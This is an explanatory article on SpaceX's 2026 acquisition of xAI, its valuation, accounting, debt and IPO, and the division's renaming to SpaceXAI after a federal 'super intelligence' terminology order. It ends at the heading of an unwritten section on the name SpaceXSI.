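# The renaming of xAI as SpaceXAI after its merger with SpaceX

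## xAI, X and SpaceX before the merger

In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, the artificial intelligence (AI) company that Musk had founded in 2023. xAI made the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X, formerly Twitter. On 6 July 2026 xAI became SpaceXAI, and on 4 October Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI, short for "SpaceX Super Intelligence".

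### Brands, companies and segments

A purchase and a renaming change different things, and a few business terms help distinguish them. A brand is a name and logo that the public sees. A legal entity is a company that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. A subsidiary is a legal entity that another company controls, usually by owning all or most of its shares. A division is a part of a business that managers run as a unit, whether or not it has its own legal entity. A reporting segment is a part of a listed company whose revenue, profit and spending appear separately in the published accounts.

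Suppose Miller Foods owns a subsidiary, Harbour Bread Ltd, which runs a bakery under the sign "Anna's". If Miller changes the sign to "Miller's Bread", the brand changes, but Harbour Bread Ltd still holds the lease, employs the bakers and owes money to the bank. If Miller sells its shares in Harbour Bread Ltd to a supermarket chain, the owner changes, but the sign can stay. Miller could also change the bakery's manager or move the bakery to another segment of its accounts without the landlord or customers noticing.

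### xAI

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated X.AI in Nevada in March 2023. The company launched publicly on 12 July with a website that listed a team of twelve men, including Musk. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported that most of the twelve had worked at Google or at DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London. The team included Igor Babuschkin and Christian Szegedy, former Google researchers, and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto, who co-wrote a 2014 paper on training neural networks that was then the most cited in the field. The company's stated aim was to "understand the true nature of the universe". According to its website, it was separate from X Corp., the owner of Twitter, but would work closely with Twitter and Tesla, Musk's car company.

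Musk helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, left its board in 2018 and often criticized it afterwards, above all for setting up a for-profit arm. Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, say he started xAI partly because he disliked OpenAI. In March 2023, the month xAI was incorporated in Nevada, Musk joined researchers and executives in calling for a pause in the training of powerful AI models. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed for a pause while speeding up his own effort. xAI did, however, take on an adviser, Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had warned that fast AI development could threaten human existence.

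xAI's early legal form also carried a public promise. It was a Nevada benefit corporation (often called a public-benefit corporation), a for-profit company that commits itself to a social purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The purpose in xAI's filing, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’*, was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company against that purpose every year, and required xAI to publish a report on its public impact, as The Decoder noted. Enforcement was another matter. Members of the public could not sue over the promise; only a director or a large shareholder could, through a special proceeding. International Business Times' *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* places the filing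 in late November 2023, some eight months after the incorporation, so the commitment may have been an addition to the company and not one of its founding terms. It did not last long in any case: by May 2024 xAI had given up the status.

#### Grok

xAI announced its first product, Grok, on 3 November 2023. Grok is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge quantities of text and uses them to write new text. Making and running such a model involves two kinds of work. In training, computers adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. In inference, the finished model produces answers for users. Training is a large bill that comes due with each new model, while the bill for inference grows with the number of people who use it and the length of the answers they want.

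According to xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company developed Grok-1, the model behind the first Grok chatbot, in four months. In that time it trained a prototype with 33 billion parameters, and it made large improvements in reasoning and coding in the last two months. xAI gave Grok a joking, "rebellious" manner and advertised its willingness to answer questions that most other AI systems refused. Above all, the company stressed Grok's real-time access to posts on X.

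xAI called Grok-1 a frontier model, the industry's term for a model at the leading edge of what AI can do at the time. No agreed test decides which models qualify, and companies apply the word freely to their own. By xAI's own measurements Grok-1 was good but not in front. It answered 73% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, against 70% for GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model, and 86.4% for GPT-4, the newer one. xAI was worried that its models might have seen the standard test questions during training, so its staff also marked answers to a Hungarian school-leaving mathematics exam published after they had collected their data. Grok-1 scored 59% and GPT-4 scored 68%. Later versions closed much of the distance. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document written for prospective buyers of its shares, puts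 Grok at frontier level on a test of expert-written science questions within two years of the first release.

#### Colossus and the measure of a data center

xAI's explanation for the gap in 2023 was that only models with far more training data and computing resources had beaten Grok-1. The remedy was to build. AI companies train and run their models mainly on GPUs, or graphics processing units, chips that engineers first designed for drawing images and that perform a great many simple calculations at once. "Compute" is the industry's word for the GPUs together with the networks, storage and electrical equipment that make them usable. The networks matter because a large training run spreads one job over the whole installation. xAI wrote in 2023 of keeping tens of thousands of GPUs in step for months, with any broken chip or loose cable able to upset the run.

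Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, came online at the start of September 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Musk said it was built in 122 days and called it the most powerful AI training system in the world. That would put the start of construction in early May, but Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had selected the site only in June, so Musk presumably counted from work that preceded the public choice of Memphis. The speed was remarkable by either date. SpaceX later compared the 122 days with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data center on an empty site, but that comparison favors xAI, which had moved into the shell of an existing factory.

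Companies give the size of AI data centers in units of electrical power, usually megawatts or gigawatts. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, or a billion watts. One reason for using power is that chip counts mislead when the chips differ. Musk planned to expand Colossus to 200,000 GPUs within months, including 50,000 of a newer type that Fortune described as roughly twice as powerful. The other reason is that electricity often limits how many chips a company can run, since it needs a grid connection or its own generators. The first Colossus needed about 150 megawatts at its peak, or about 1,500 watts per GPU, including cooling and networking. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would hold between six and seven times as many chips. Power is only a rough measure of computing capacity, because each generation of chips does more with the same electricity.

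xAI went on expanding around Memphis. SpaceX uses the name Colossus II for the later data centers there and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In January 2026 Mississippi officials announced that xAI would spend $20 billion on a data center near the Tennessee border, its third in the area. Its name was MACROHARDRR, which Condon and O'Brien take for a pun on Microsoft.

### X

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion, including debt. Early in 2023 he merged Twitter, Inc. into a new company, X Corp., but the site kept the name Twitter until July 2023, when it became X.

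On 28 March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had acquired X. X Holdings Corp., which owned the social network, and X.AI Corp., which developed Grok, each became a wholly owned subsidiary of a new company, X.AI Holdings Corp. From then on "xAI" could mean either the developer of Grok or the parent company that also owned X, and SpaceX's filings use it for the parent. Shareholders received shares in the new parent in exchange for their old ones, with no cash paid, so the values Musk assigned to the two companies determined how much of the parent each company's shareholders would own.

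Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, according to Turner's *Musk says his xAI startup bought X at $33 billion valuation* (2025). The figure for X was its $45 billion valuation, slightly more than Musk had paid for it, minus $12 billion of debt. The two equity values add up to $113 billion, consistent with the figure of more than $100 billion in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025). At those values, X's shareholders would hold about 29% of the new parent.

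Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer and seller had bargained over the price. Outsiders could not check it against published accounts because, as Ortutay (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*, both companies were private and did not have to disclose their finances. In February Musk had sounded out investors about putting money into xAI at a valuation of about $75 billion, and X had just raised close to $1 billion from investors at roughly its 2022 value. The valuations in the deal were therefore consistent with what Musk was seeking for xAI and what investors had recently accepted for X, though this is weaker support than an open sale would have given.

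The exchange gave Musk's partners in the Twitter purchase a share in the value of his AI company, as Bensinger observed in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*. They may already have been due some of it, since Gizmodo had earlier relayed a report by The Information that X's investors would own a quarter of xAI. X was recovering but modest in size. The research firm Emarketer expected its worldwide advertising sales to grow 16.5% in 2025, to $2.26 billion. It offered xAI text for training and a ready audience for Grok. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, said xAI could now also control other companies' access to X's data, or cut it off.

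### SpaceX

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 with the eventual goal of settling Mars, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*. Its oldest business is launching satellites, cargo and people into orbit for a fee. Its main rocket, the Falcon 9, first flew in 2010. In December 2015 SpaceX landed the rocket's first stage, the large lower section that other operators threw away after one flight, and by 2017 it was reusing these stages routinely. Since 2023 SpaceX has carried more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year. That figure includes its own satellites, so it is not the company's share of the market for paid launches.

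Those satellites belong to Starlink, which sells internet access. SpaceX launched the first in 2019 and opened the service to customers in 2020. The satellites fly in low Earth orbit, close enough for signals to make the round trip quickly, and customers connect through a small dish. Starlink serves households in places where cables are scarce, as well as ships, aircraft, businesses and public agencies. In January 2024 SpaceX began adding satellites that connect directly to ordinary mobile phones.

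Both businesses have government customers. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the US national security launch program, and all five American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station for NASA. It also sells Starlink connections to governments and builds Starshield, a separate, more secure satellite network for US agencies.

SpaceX's operating profit came from Starlink. The company has three reporting segments: Space, which includes the launch business; Connectivity, which is mostly Starlink; and AI, which includes xAI and X. In 2025 Connectivity brought in $11.4 billion in revenue, 50% more than the year before, and made an operating profit (profit before interest and tax) of $4.4 billion. Space brought in $4.1 billion and lost $657 million after spending $3.0 billion on research and development for Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX intends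 to make fully reusable. Without that spending, Space would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion. SpaceX does not report government contracts as a separate segment, so their profitability cannot be determined from these results.

xAI's finances were of another kind. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue beside SpaceX's, much of it from Musk's other businesses. The AI segment's operating loss for 2025 was $6.4 billion, about $2 billion more than Starlink and the rest of Connectivity had earned.

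## How SpaceX acquired xAI, and what the $1.25 trillion figure means

Musk announced on 2 February 2026 that SpaceX had bought xAI, and the deal closed the same day. SpaceX paid almost entirely in its own shares, so xAI's shareholders became shareholders of SpaceX. SpaceX became the sole owner of xAI and, through it, of X.

### The exchange of shares

SpaceX gave xAI shareholders 0.1433 of its own shares for each xAI share. This exchange ratio is the price of an xAI share in the deal, $75.46, divided by the price of a SpaceX share, $526.59. Fortune (2026), relaying a report by Bloomberg, gave $526.59 as xAI's share price, but the division produces the ratio only if that was the price of a SpaceX share. The Decoder also put SpaceX's shares at just under $527.

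An investor with 10,000 xAI shares received 1,433 SpaceX shares, worth about $754,600. Eligible current and former xAI employees could take $75.46 a share in cash instead. SpaceX issued 443.4 million shares and paid $2.9 billion in cash. Of the new shares, 321.7 million were Class A, with one vote each. The other 121.7 million were Class B, with ten votes each, and went to holders of xAI's own high-vote stock.

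Those figures predate 4 May 2026, when SpaceX split each of its shares into five. The split changed the number of shares and the price of each, but not the percentage of the company each investor owned. Adjusted for the split, the exchange ratio is 0.7165, the merger price of a SpaceX share is $105.32, and the investor's 1,433 shares become 7,165. SpaceX's filing uses both pre-split and post-split share counts, so it lists the shares issued for xAI as 443.4 million in one place and 2.2 billion in another.

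Tesla became a SpaceX shareholder through the same exchange. In January 2026 it had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, at $75.46 a share, once regulators allowed it. The merger closed first, and Tesla's right to buy xAI shares became a right to buy SpaceX shares. When the regulatory waiting period ended in March, SpaceX issued Tesla 3.8 million shares (19 million after the split), a stake of less than 1%.

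xAI's parent company also changed its legal form. Before the merger it was X.AI Holdings Corp., a corporation, and afterwards it was X.AI Holdings LLC. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a legal entity just as a corporation is, but its owners have more freedom in how they run it, which suits a subsidiary with a single owner. The companies beneath it carried on. X Corp. and X.AI LLC, for example, guaranteed a loan to SpaceX a month later.

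### The value of the combined company

The $1.25 trillion figure was the combined value of SpaceX and xAI. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX was valued at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The price of xAI was therefore about a fifth of the total.

The number of shares SpaceX issued supports the reported split. At $526.59 each, 443.4 million shares come to $233 billion, and the cash brings the total to $236 billion. Two items probably explain most of the remaining $14 billion. SpaceX already owned about 55 million xAI shares, worth $4.1 billion at the merger price, which it canceled without payment. It also converted xAI employees' stock options and unvested share awards into SpaceX ones, which do not count as issued shares until the employees exercise or earn them.

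The portion of the combined company that went to xAI's owners is xAI's value divided by the total:

250 ÷ (1,000 + 250) = 20%

Counting shares gives nearly the same answer. The 2.2 billion new shares were just under 20% of the 11.2 billion outstanding in May 2026, excluding 1.3 billion that Musk can vote but has yet to earn. The $1.25 trillion figure seems to have been the value of the shares alone, since 11.2 billion shares at $105.32 come to $1.18 trillion before any options are counted. Fortune described the figure as enterprise value, which normally includes a company's debt.

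Suppose xAI was worth half as much, $125 billion, and SpaceX was worth the full $1 trillion. The combined company would have been worth $1,125 billion, and a fair exchange would have given xAI's owners 11.1% of it. They received 20%, which would have been worth $225 billion, or $100 billion more than they brought in. SpaceX's earlier shareholders would have lost that $100 billion, since their 80% would have been worth $900 billion.

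The share of the combined company due to xAI's owners depended only on the ratio between the two companies' values. If both had been worth half of what the deal assumed, that share would still have been 20%. SpaceX's price therefore matters as much as xAI's, and it had risen quickly. In December 2025, according to The Decoder, SpaceX was aiming for $421 a share in a sale of existing stock. That price would have valued it at about $800 billion and given xAI's owners nearly 24% of the combined company. The 25% increase in two months favored SpaceX's existing shareholders.

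### Accounting for companies under common control

When a company buys another from unrelated owners, it normally records what it bought at current value. If it pays more than the identifiable assets are worth, it records the excess as an asset called goodwill. The buyer's accounts include the new subsidiary's revenue and losses from the day of the purchase, and the accounts for earlier years don't change.

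SpaceX added xAI's assets and debts to its own at the values in xAI's books and recorded no new goodwill. It could do this because Musk held a majority of the votes in SpaceX, xAI and X from 2023 through 2025, and accounting rules treat a merger of companies under common control as a rearrangement of things the same person already controlled. SpaceX also restated its accounts for past years as if the companies had been together all along, and removed transactions between them.

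SpaceX's rewritten accounts include xAI and X in periods before SpaceX owned them. They show an operating loss of $2.6 billion for 2025, although SpaceX did not own xAI at any point that year. Without the AI segment, they would show an operating profit of $3.8 billion. Revenue for 2025 is $18.7 billion with xAI and X and $15.5 billion without them, so some of the apparent growth between older press reports of SpaceX's revenue and the new accounts comes from including those businesses. The 2023 accounts need particular care because they include a $3.8 billion write-down in the AI segment, which then consisted mostly of X, since xAI had only begun work in March.

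Shareholders' equity, the accounting value of what shareholders own after debts, can also mislead. It rose from $2.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $34.5 billion three months later, even though SpaceX lost $4.3 billion in those months. Most of the increase came from reclassifying preferred shares that xAI had sold to raise money, which give investors a claim ahead of ordinary shareholders. Accountants had recorded $37.5 billion of these shares outside equity until the merger converted them into ordinary SpaceX shares, which count as equity.

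The method also means that most of the $250 billion does not appear as an asset in SpaceX's accounts. At the end of March 2026, SpaceX had total assets of $102 billion on its books, including $11.7 billion of goodwill. A buyer that had recorded $200 billion of goodwill would have to write it down if the purchase turned out badly, which would show shareholders that it had overpaid, but SpaceX has no goodwill entry of that size.

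### xAI's debt and the bridge loan

SpaceX took on a good deal of expensive debt with xAI. SpaceX had a $1.5 billion credit line of its own, which it had not drawn on. X and xAI owed $17.5 billion in loans and notes (a form of bond) at the end of 2025:

| Debt | Amount owed | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| X, loan from 2022 | $6.5 billion | benchmark rate plus 6.5 points |
| X, loan from 2025 | $6.0 billion | 9.5% |
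| xAI, fixed-rate loan | $1.0 billion | 12.5% |
| xAI, floating-rate loan | $1.0 billion | benchmark rate plus 7.25 points |
| xAI, notes | $3.0 billion | 12.5% |

X's older loan dates from the year Musk bought Twitter. xAI did all of its borrowing in June 2025, at rates that show lenders thought it risky. An xAI subsidiary had also sold computing equipment to an investment firm, Valor Equity Partners, and rented it back. Accountants treat that arrangement as a loan, so it added another $4.5 billion to the debt.

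The merger immediately put SpaceX in technical default on its credit line. SpaceX had not missed a payment, but xAI's debt broke the agreement's limit on how much SpaceX's subsidiaries could owe. The banks waived the breach on 2 March 2026. On the same day, SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan from a group of banks, a short-term loan it expected to replace soon with other funding. The loan is due in September 2027, with an option to extend to March 2028.

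SpaceX used the bridge loan to pay off all five debts in the table. That cost $18.9 billion, including accrued interest and about $1.2 billion in early repayment penalties. The new loan had an effective interest rate of 4.58% at the end of March. At the stated rates, refinancing saved about $1 billion a year in interest, enough to recover the penalties in a little over a year.

The saving came from putting SpaceX's credit behind the debt. Lenders had previously relied on X and xAI for repayment, but SpaceX was now the borrower, with three of its AI and X subsidiaries as guarantors. The loan's terms prohibit SpaceX from moving the Starlink business out of the group. They also require it to use money from a public share sale to pay off the rest of the bridge loan within six months. Some of new investors' money could therefore go toward debts from Musk's earlier ventures.

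### Whether the deal was fair to SpaceX's shareholders

SpaceX's earlier shareholders gave up a fifth of their company. The exchange was fair to them if xAI was worth roughly $250 billion, someone bargained on their behalf, and SpaceX gained something from owning xAI that it could not have bought for less.

#### xAI's worth

The best evidence for the valuation is that other investors had just paid the merger price of $75.46 a share for preferred stock in xAI's last funding round, Series E. xAI had raised $13.5 billion this way by the end of 2025, and SpaceX's accounts show that it sold another $5.9 billion of preferred stock in early 2026 at about $75 a share.

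There are reasons to discount that evidence. Series E investors had the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if someone bought xAI or it closed down. An ordinary share without that protection should be worth less than $75.46, but the merger exchanged ordinary and preferred shares at the same ratio. The price had also risen fast. Earlier in 2025 xAI had sold shares at $36.56, less than half the Series E price. SpaceX bought some of those for about $2 billion, and the merger price doubled the value of that stake on paper. In March 2025 Musk had valued xAI and X together at $113 billion. xAI had since raised and spent a lot of money, but the money it raised accounts for only a small part of the increase to $250 billion.

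#### The bargaining

Musk controlled both companies and was an officer and director of both. Gibson Dunn acted for SpaceX and Sullivan & Cromwell for xAI (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). Having separate lawyers gives limited protection against Musk's conflict of interest, since lawyers take instructions from the people who run their client.

Musk controlled both companies, but whether he would gain from a high price for xAI depended partly on how much of each he owned. Someone with the same percentage of both would neither gain nor lose from a change in the exchange ratio, while someone who owned more of xAI would gain from a higher price for it. Musk also had a further interest in xAI's value, because in November 2025 xAI had promised him shares for reaching certain valuations. He reached the first of these before the merger, which brought him 25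 million SpaceX shares (counted after the split), worth about $2.7 billion at the merger price. SpaceX canceled those shares in March and replaced them with 302 million that he will earn only if SpaceX reaches much higher valuations and builds data centers away from Earth on an enormous scale.

At least one other SpaceX director had business with xAI. Antonio Gracias founded and runs Valor, the firm that rents computing equipment to xAI's subsidiary. Valor signed two of its leases before or around the time of the merger and a third in April. The three leases provide for more than $20 billion in payments, which SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees.

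The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about the legal liability of directors and officers, says that if two listed companies under Musk's control had merged, a committee of independent directors would normally have examined the deal with outside advisers, a bank would have given an opinion on the price, and shareholders would have voted. Because SpaceX and xAI were both private, Musk could set the values, close the deal and inform investors afterwards. In the blog's view, this delayed scrutiny until the public share sale.

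The legal test for such a deal depends on which state's law applies. Delaware courts often ask a controlling shareholder to show "entire fairness", which covers both the price and the way the parties reached it. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and The D&O Diary found records of two companies set up in Nevada on 21 January 2026 to carry out the merger. Nevada law presumes that directors acted properly and generally holds them personally liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowing violations of law. To the extent that Nevada law governs the merger, a shareholder who objects only that the price was too high would have a much harder case than in Delaware.

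#### What SpaceX gained

Musk's stated reason for the merger was that AI computing would have to move into orbit, and SpaceX could carry it there. If xAI was worth the full $250 billion, SpaceX's shareholders broke even without any gain from the merger. If it was worth $125 billion, the merger would have to create another $125 billion of value before their 80% of the combined company was worth the $1 trillion they had started with. The less xAI was worth, the more the case that the deal was fair to them depends on computing in orbit.

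Critics saw the merger as a rescue of xAI. Bloomberg Law called it a "lifeline" and pointed to xAI's better-funded rivals. This view has considerable merit, because xAI was paying 12.5% on some of its debt and its data centers needed far more money than it earned. But xAI had just sold more than $13 billion of shares, so it could still raise money, and "rescue" may overstate how close it was to failing. A rescue can also be fair to SpaceX if the price reflects the risk. Here the price was the same one investors had paid when xAI still had to carry its own debts.

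#### Complaints and lawsuits

The first organized complaint came in June 2026 from SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions. It objected that SpaceX's financial statements did not mention the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the group thought the departures should have led SpaceX to reassess the value of xAI's assets. About half of the original twelve co-founders had left by March, according to The D&O Diary. SOC urged the SEC to vet companies thoroughly before they sell shares, but it owned no SpaceX stock itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The accounting method also weakens its complaint, because none of the merger's price was recorded as goodwill, so a reassessment could only have reduced the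 older and much smaller values carried over from xAI's and X's books.

Before the merger, a group of pension funds and other Tesla investors sued Musk and Tesla's other directors in Delaware over several matters, including his AI projects outside Tesla, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025). In April 2025, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it did little more than "nitpick" Musk's behavior. The suit concerns what Musk owed Tesla, so a victory for the investors would not settle whether SpaceX paid too much for xAI.

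### The June 2026 share sale

Four months after the merger, SpaceX raised $75 billion in an initial public offering (IPO), selling the public 555.6 million new shares at $135 each. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) puts that at more than double the previous record, which the oil company Saudi Aramco set in 2019. The banks managing the sale could buy another 83.3 million shares at the same price. Trading was due to begin on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June under the symbol SPCX.

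At $135 a share, SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion. Roytburg (2026) had already reported the price on 3 June in *SpaceX reveals its share price and record valuation*. Companies usually publish a price range first and narrow it as they learn what investors will pay. SpaceX instead named a single price in advance, which Stocktwits' *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B* called unconventional.

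The new shareholders got very little say in the company. In its preliminary prospectus, SpaceX expected Musk to hold 82.4% of the votes after the sale, and The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026) gives 82% for the final terms. (A table in the prospectus shows 84.4% because it includes shares Musk could get by exercising his stock options.) He owns fewer than half of the shares, but most of his are Class B, which carry ten votes each. Class B shareholders alone elect a majority of the board, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. He owns more than 90% of that class, so in practice nobody can remove him without his consent.

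The price per share rose 28% between the February merger and the IPO, from $105.32 to $135. This is a better comparison than the total valuation, which rose from $1.25 trillion to $1.77 trillion, because the later total includes $75 billion of new cash and the 1.3 billion shares that Musk has yet to earn. IPO investors were willing to pay more for shares in the combined company than the merger had assumed, though this doesn't prove that the February valuation was right, or even low. Shareholders who had kept their stock since February were better off on paper, including Tesla, whose $2 billion stake was worth about $2.6 billion.

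However, the price is less informative than it looks, because SpaceX sold only about 4% of its shares and buyers in June knew of contracts it had signed since the merger. Geo News (2026) reported that some analysts doubted whether the valuation was justified.

More importantly, the buyers priced the combined company, while the fairness of the merger depends on how much of the value came from each side. At $135, the shares that existed before the sale were worth about $1.69 trillion. If $1.35 trillion of this came from rockets and satellites and $340 billion from the AI division, the AI division would account for a fifth of the total, and xAI's owners would have received about the right amount. But the share price would also be $135 if the rockets and satellites were worth $1.6 trillion and the AI division only $90 billion, in which case xAI's owners would have received about four times their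 due.

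## What the new names changed and what they left alone

On 6 May 2026, three months after acquiring xAI, SpaceX used the new name SpaceXAI in its announcement that it would rent Colossus to Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Musk wrote on X the same day that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company". Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026) quotes him describing what would remain as "the AI products from SpaceX".

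Musk began using the name at once. In a post about the Anthropic deal, quoted in Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand*, he wrote that "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2". SpaceXAI had no official logo yet, so Tesla North illustrated its article with one labeled a concept. Reports also mentioned trademark filings. A company can apply for a US trademark before it uses a name, so a filing is a sign of a plan to use it.

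### From @xai to @SpaceXAI

The division's account on X kept the name xAI for another two months. On 6 July, @xai became @SpaceXAI and posted "We are now @SpaceXAI" with a short video.

Some articles give the date as 7 July because of time zones. Moon (2026) published *xAI Is Now Officially Known As SpaceXAI* at 05:44 UTC on 7 July, when it was 10:44 on Monday night in California and past 11 on Tuesday morning in India, where the Free Press Journal was preparing its own story.

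In the video, the old xAI logo folded into a new one that kept a stylized X and used the lettering of SpaceX's logo. This made the division look like part of the rocket company. Gizmodo (2026) found the result embarrassing to look at and complained that readers had to squint to see the "AI".

As of 7 July, according to the Free Press Journal, the new logo had not yet appeared on the company's website or in its regulatory filings. By early October, the website carried the name SpaceXAI. SpaceX kept its X account for rockets and satellites separate from @SpaceXAI. Grok and X kept their names, although SpaceX now presented Grok as a SpaceXAI product.

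### Whether xAI dissolved

In company law, dissolving a company ends its existence as a legal entity. The company stops trading, pays its creditors or sets money aside for them, gives what is left to its owners and files papers with the state. "Dissolved as a separate company" could mean this, or only that xAI would stop operating on its own.

SpaceX's filings fit the looser meaning. In its *S-1* (2026), made public later in May, SpaceX told investors that the merger joined its rockets and satellite network with "xAI's AI development capabilities". In June SpaceX still used "xAI" for X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries. Neither the post of 6 July nor Musk's later announcement in October mentioned a legal entity.

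The parent company's change from a corporation to an LLC in February mattered more legally than anything that happened in July, but it attracted much less attention.

SpaceX also had practical reasons to keep the old entities. X.AI LLC and X Corp. had guaranteed SpaceX's $20 billion bridge loan in March, and another xAI subsidiary rented computing equipment from Valor. To close any of these companies, SpaceX would first have had to settle or transfer such commitments. It could instead have merged the companies into itself, but it would then have taken over their contracts and debts.

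The xAI companies also have obligations to users. A user's agreement is with the legal entity named in it, and that entity remains responsible for its promises about the user's data. SpaceX would have to transfer these obligations to make a different company responsible for them.

"SpaceX" is itself a brand. The cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company's legal name as Space Exploration Technologies Corp., a Texas corporation. The name SpaceXAI therefore combined an abbreviation for the owner with a description of the product, and neither part was the name of the xAI companies that had signed the contracts.

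SpaceX's reporting segments did not change in July either. Its quarterly report, filed on 4 August, listed the same three as before, and the third was still called AI. According to the report's description, quoted by The Primer Desk, that segment covers Grok, AI services for consumers and businesses, X, and computing infrastructure. Segments are meant to follow how a company's chief executive runs the business and divides its money, so a new brand is no reason to change them. Journalists also still referred to the old name. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) called the business "the division previously known as xAI".

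| | Before 6 July 2026 | After 6 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | xAI | SpaceXAI |
| Account on X | @xai | @SpaceXAI |
| Logo | xAI's own design | A design in the style of SpaceX's |
| Product names | Grok, X | Grok, X |
| Owner | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Parent legal entity | X.AI Holdings LLC | No change announced |
| Reporting segment | AI | AI |

### Trump's order on "super intelligence"

The second change of name began in September 2026, when President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that he hoped the world's documents would follow. He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according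 to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), which found no other consultation cited in the order that followed.

Trump signed that executive order, number 14434, on 29 September, about a week after the speech. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

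The order defines "super intelligence" the same way federal law already defines artificial intelligence, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. That definition includes spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition to put before Congress, a deadline that fell on 28 November. Until Congress acts, the legal term remains "artificial intelligence".

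To researchers and AI companies, however, "superintelligence", usually written as one word, means an AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, writes that the term typically refers to a hypothetical form of intellect. A reader who knows only this older meaning could think the order, or a company named after it, was announcing a scientific breakthrough.

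#### What the order asks of companies

The order is addressed to federal departments and agencies and contains no request to companies, although a summary published with Frank (2026), *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI*, said that Trump had requested tech companies to change their terminology. The closest Trump came to a general request was the hope he expressed at the United Nations.

Federal contractors will still encounter the new term. Wiley Rein expects agencies to use it in guidance and invitations to bid, and NIST, the federal standards institute, has begun updating its public communications. SpaceX launches satellites and astronauts for the government, so its staff will presumably have to read about "SI", but that does not require the company to rename a division. Even the wording of contracts signed before the order does not have to change.

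Six technology executives, including Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House on 29 September. The accord is separate from the executive order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*) and covers safety controls for frontier models (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*). According to Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, the signers promised internal controls, outside assessments and supervision by their boards, with no legal means of enforcement. Mills lists no promise about vocabulary.

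There was informal pressure, however, and Trump even called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", Giella reports. The pressure has had mixed results even within his own administration. In early December, Giella found a State Department page that described a project as the department's main effort on "Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence" research, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) about the order on a page whose menu included the links "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov".

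Some politicians outside the federal executive branch openly refused to adopt the new term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in Congress, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for systems at or near the older, more demanding meaning.

### From SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI

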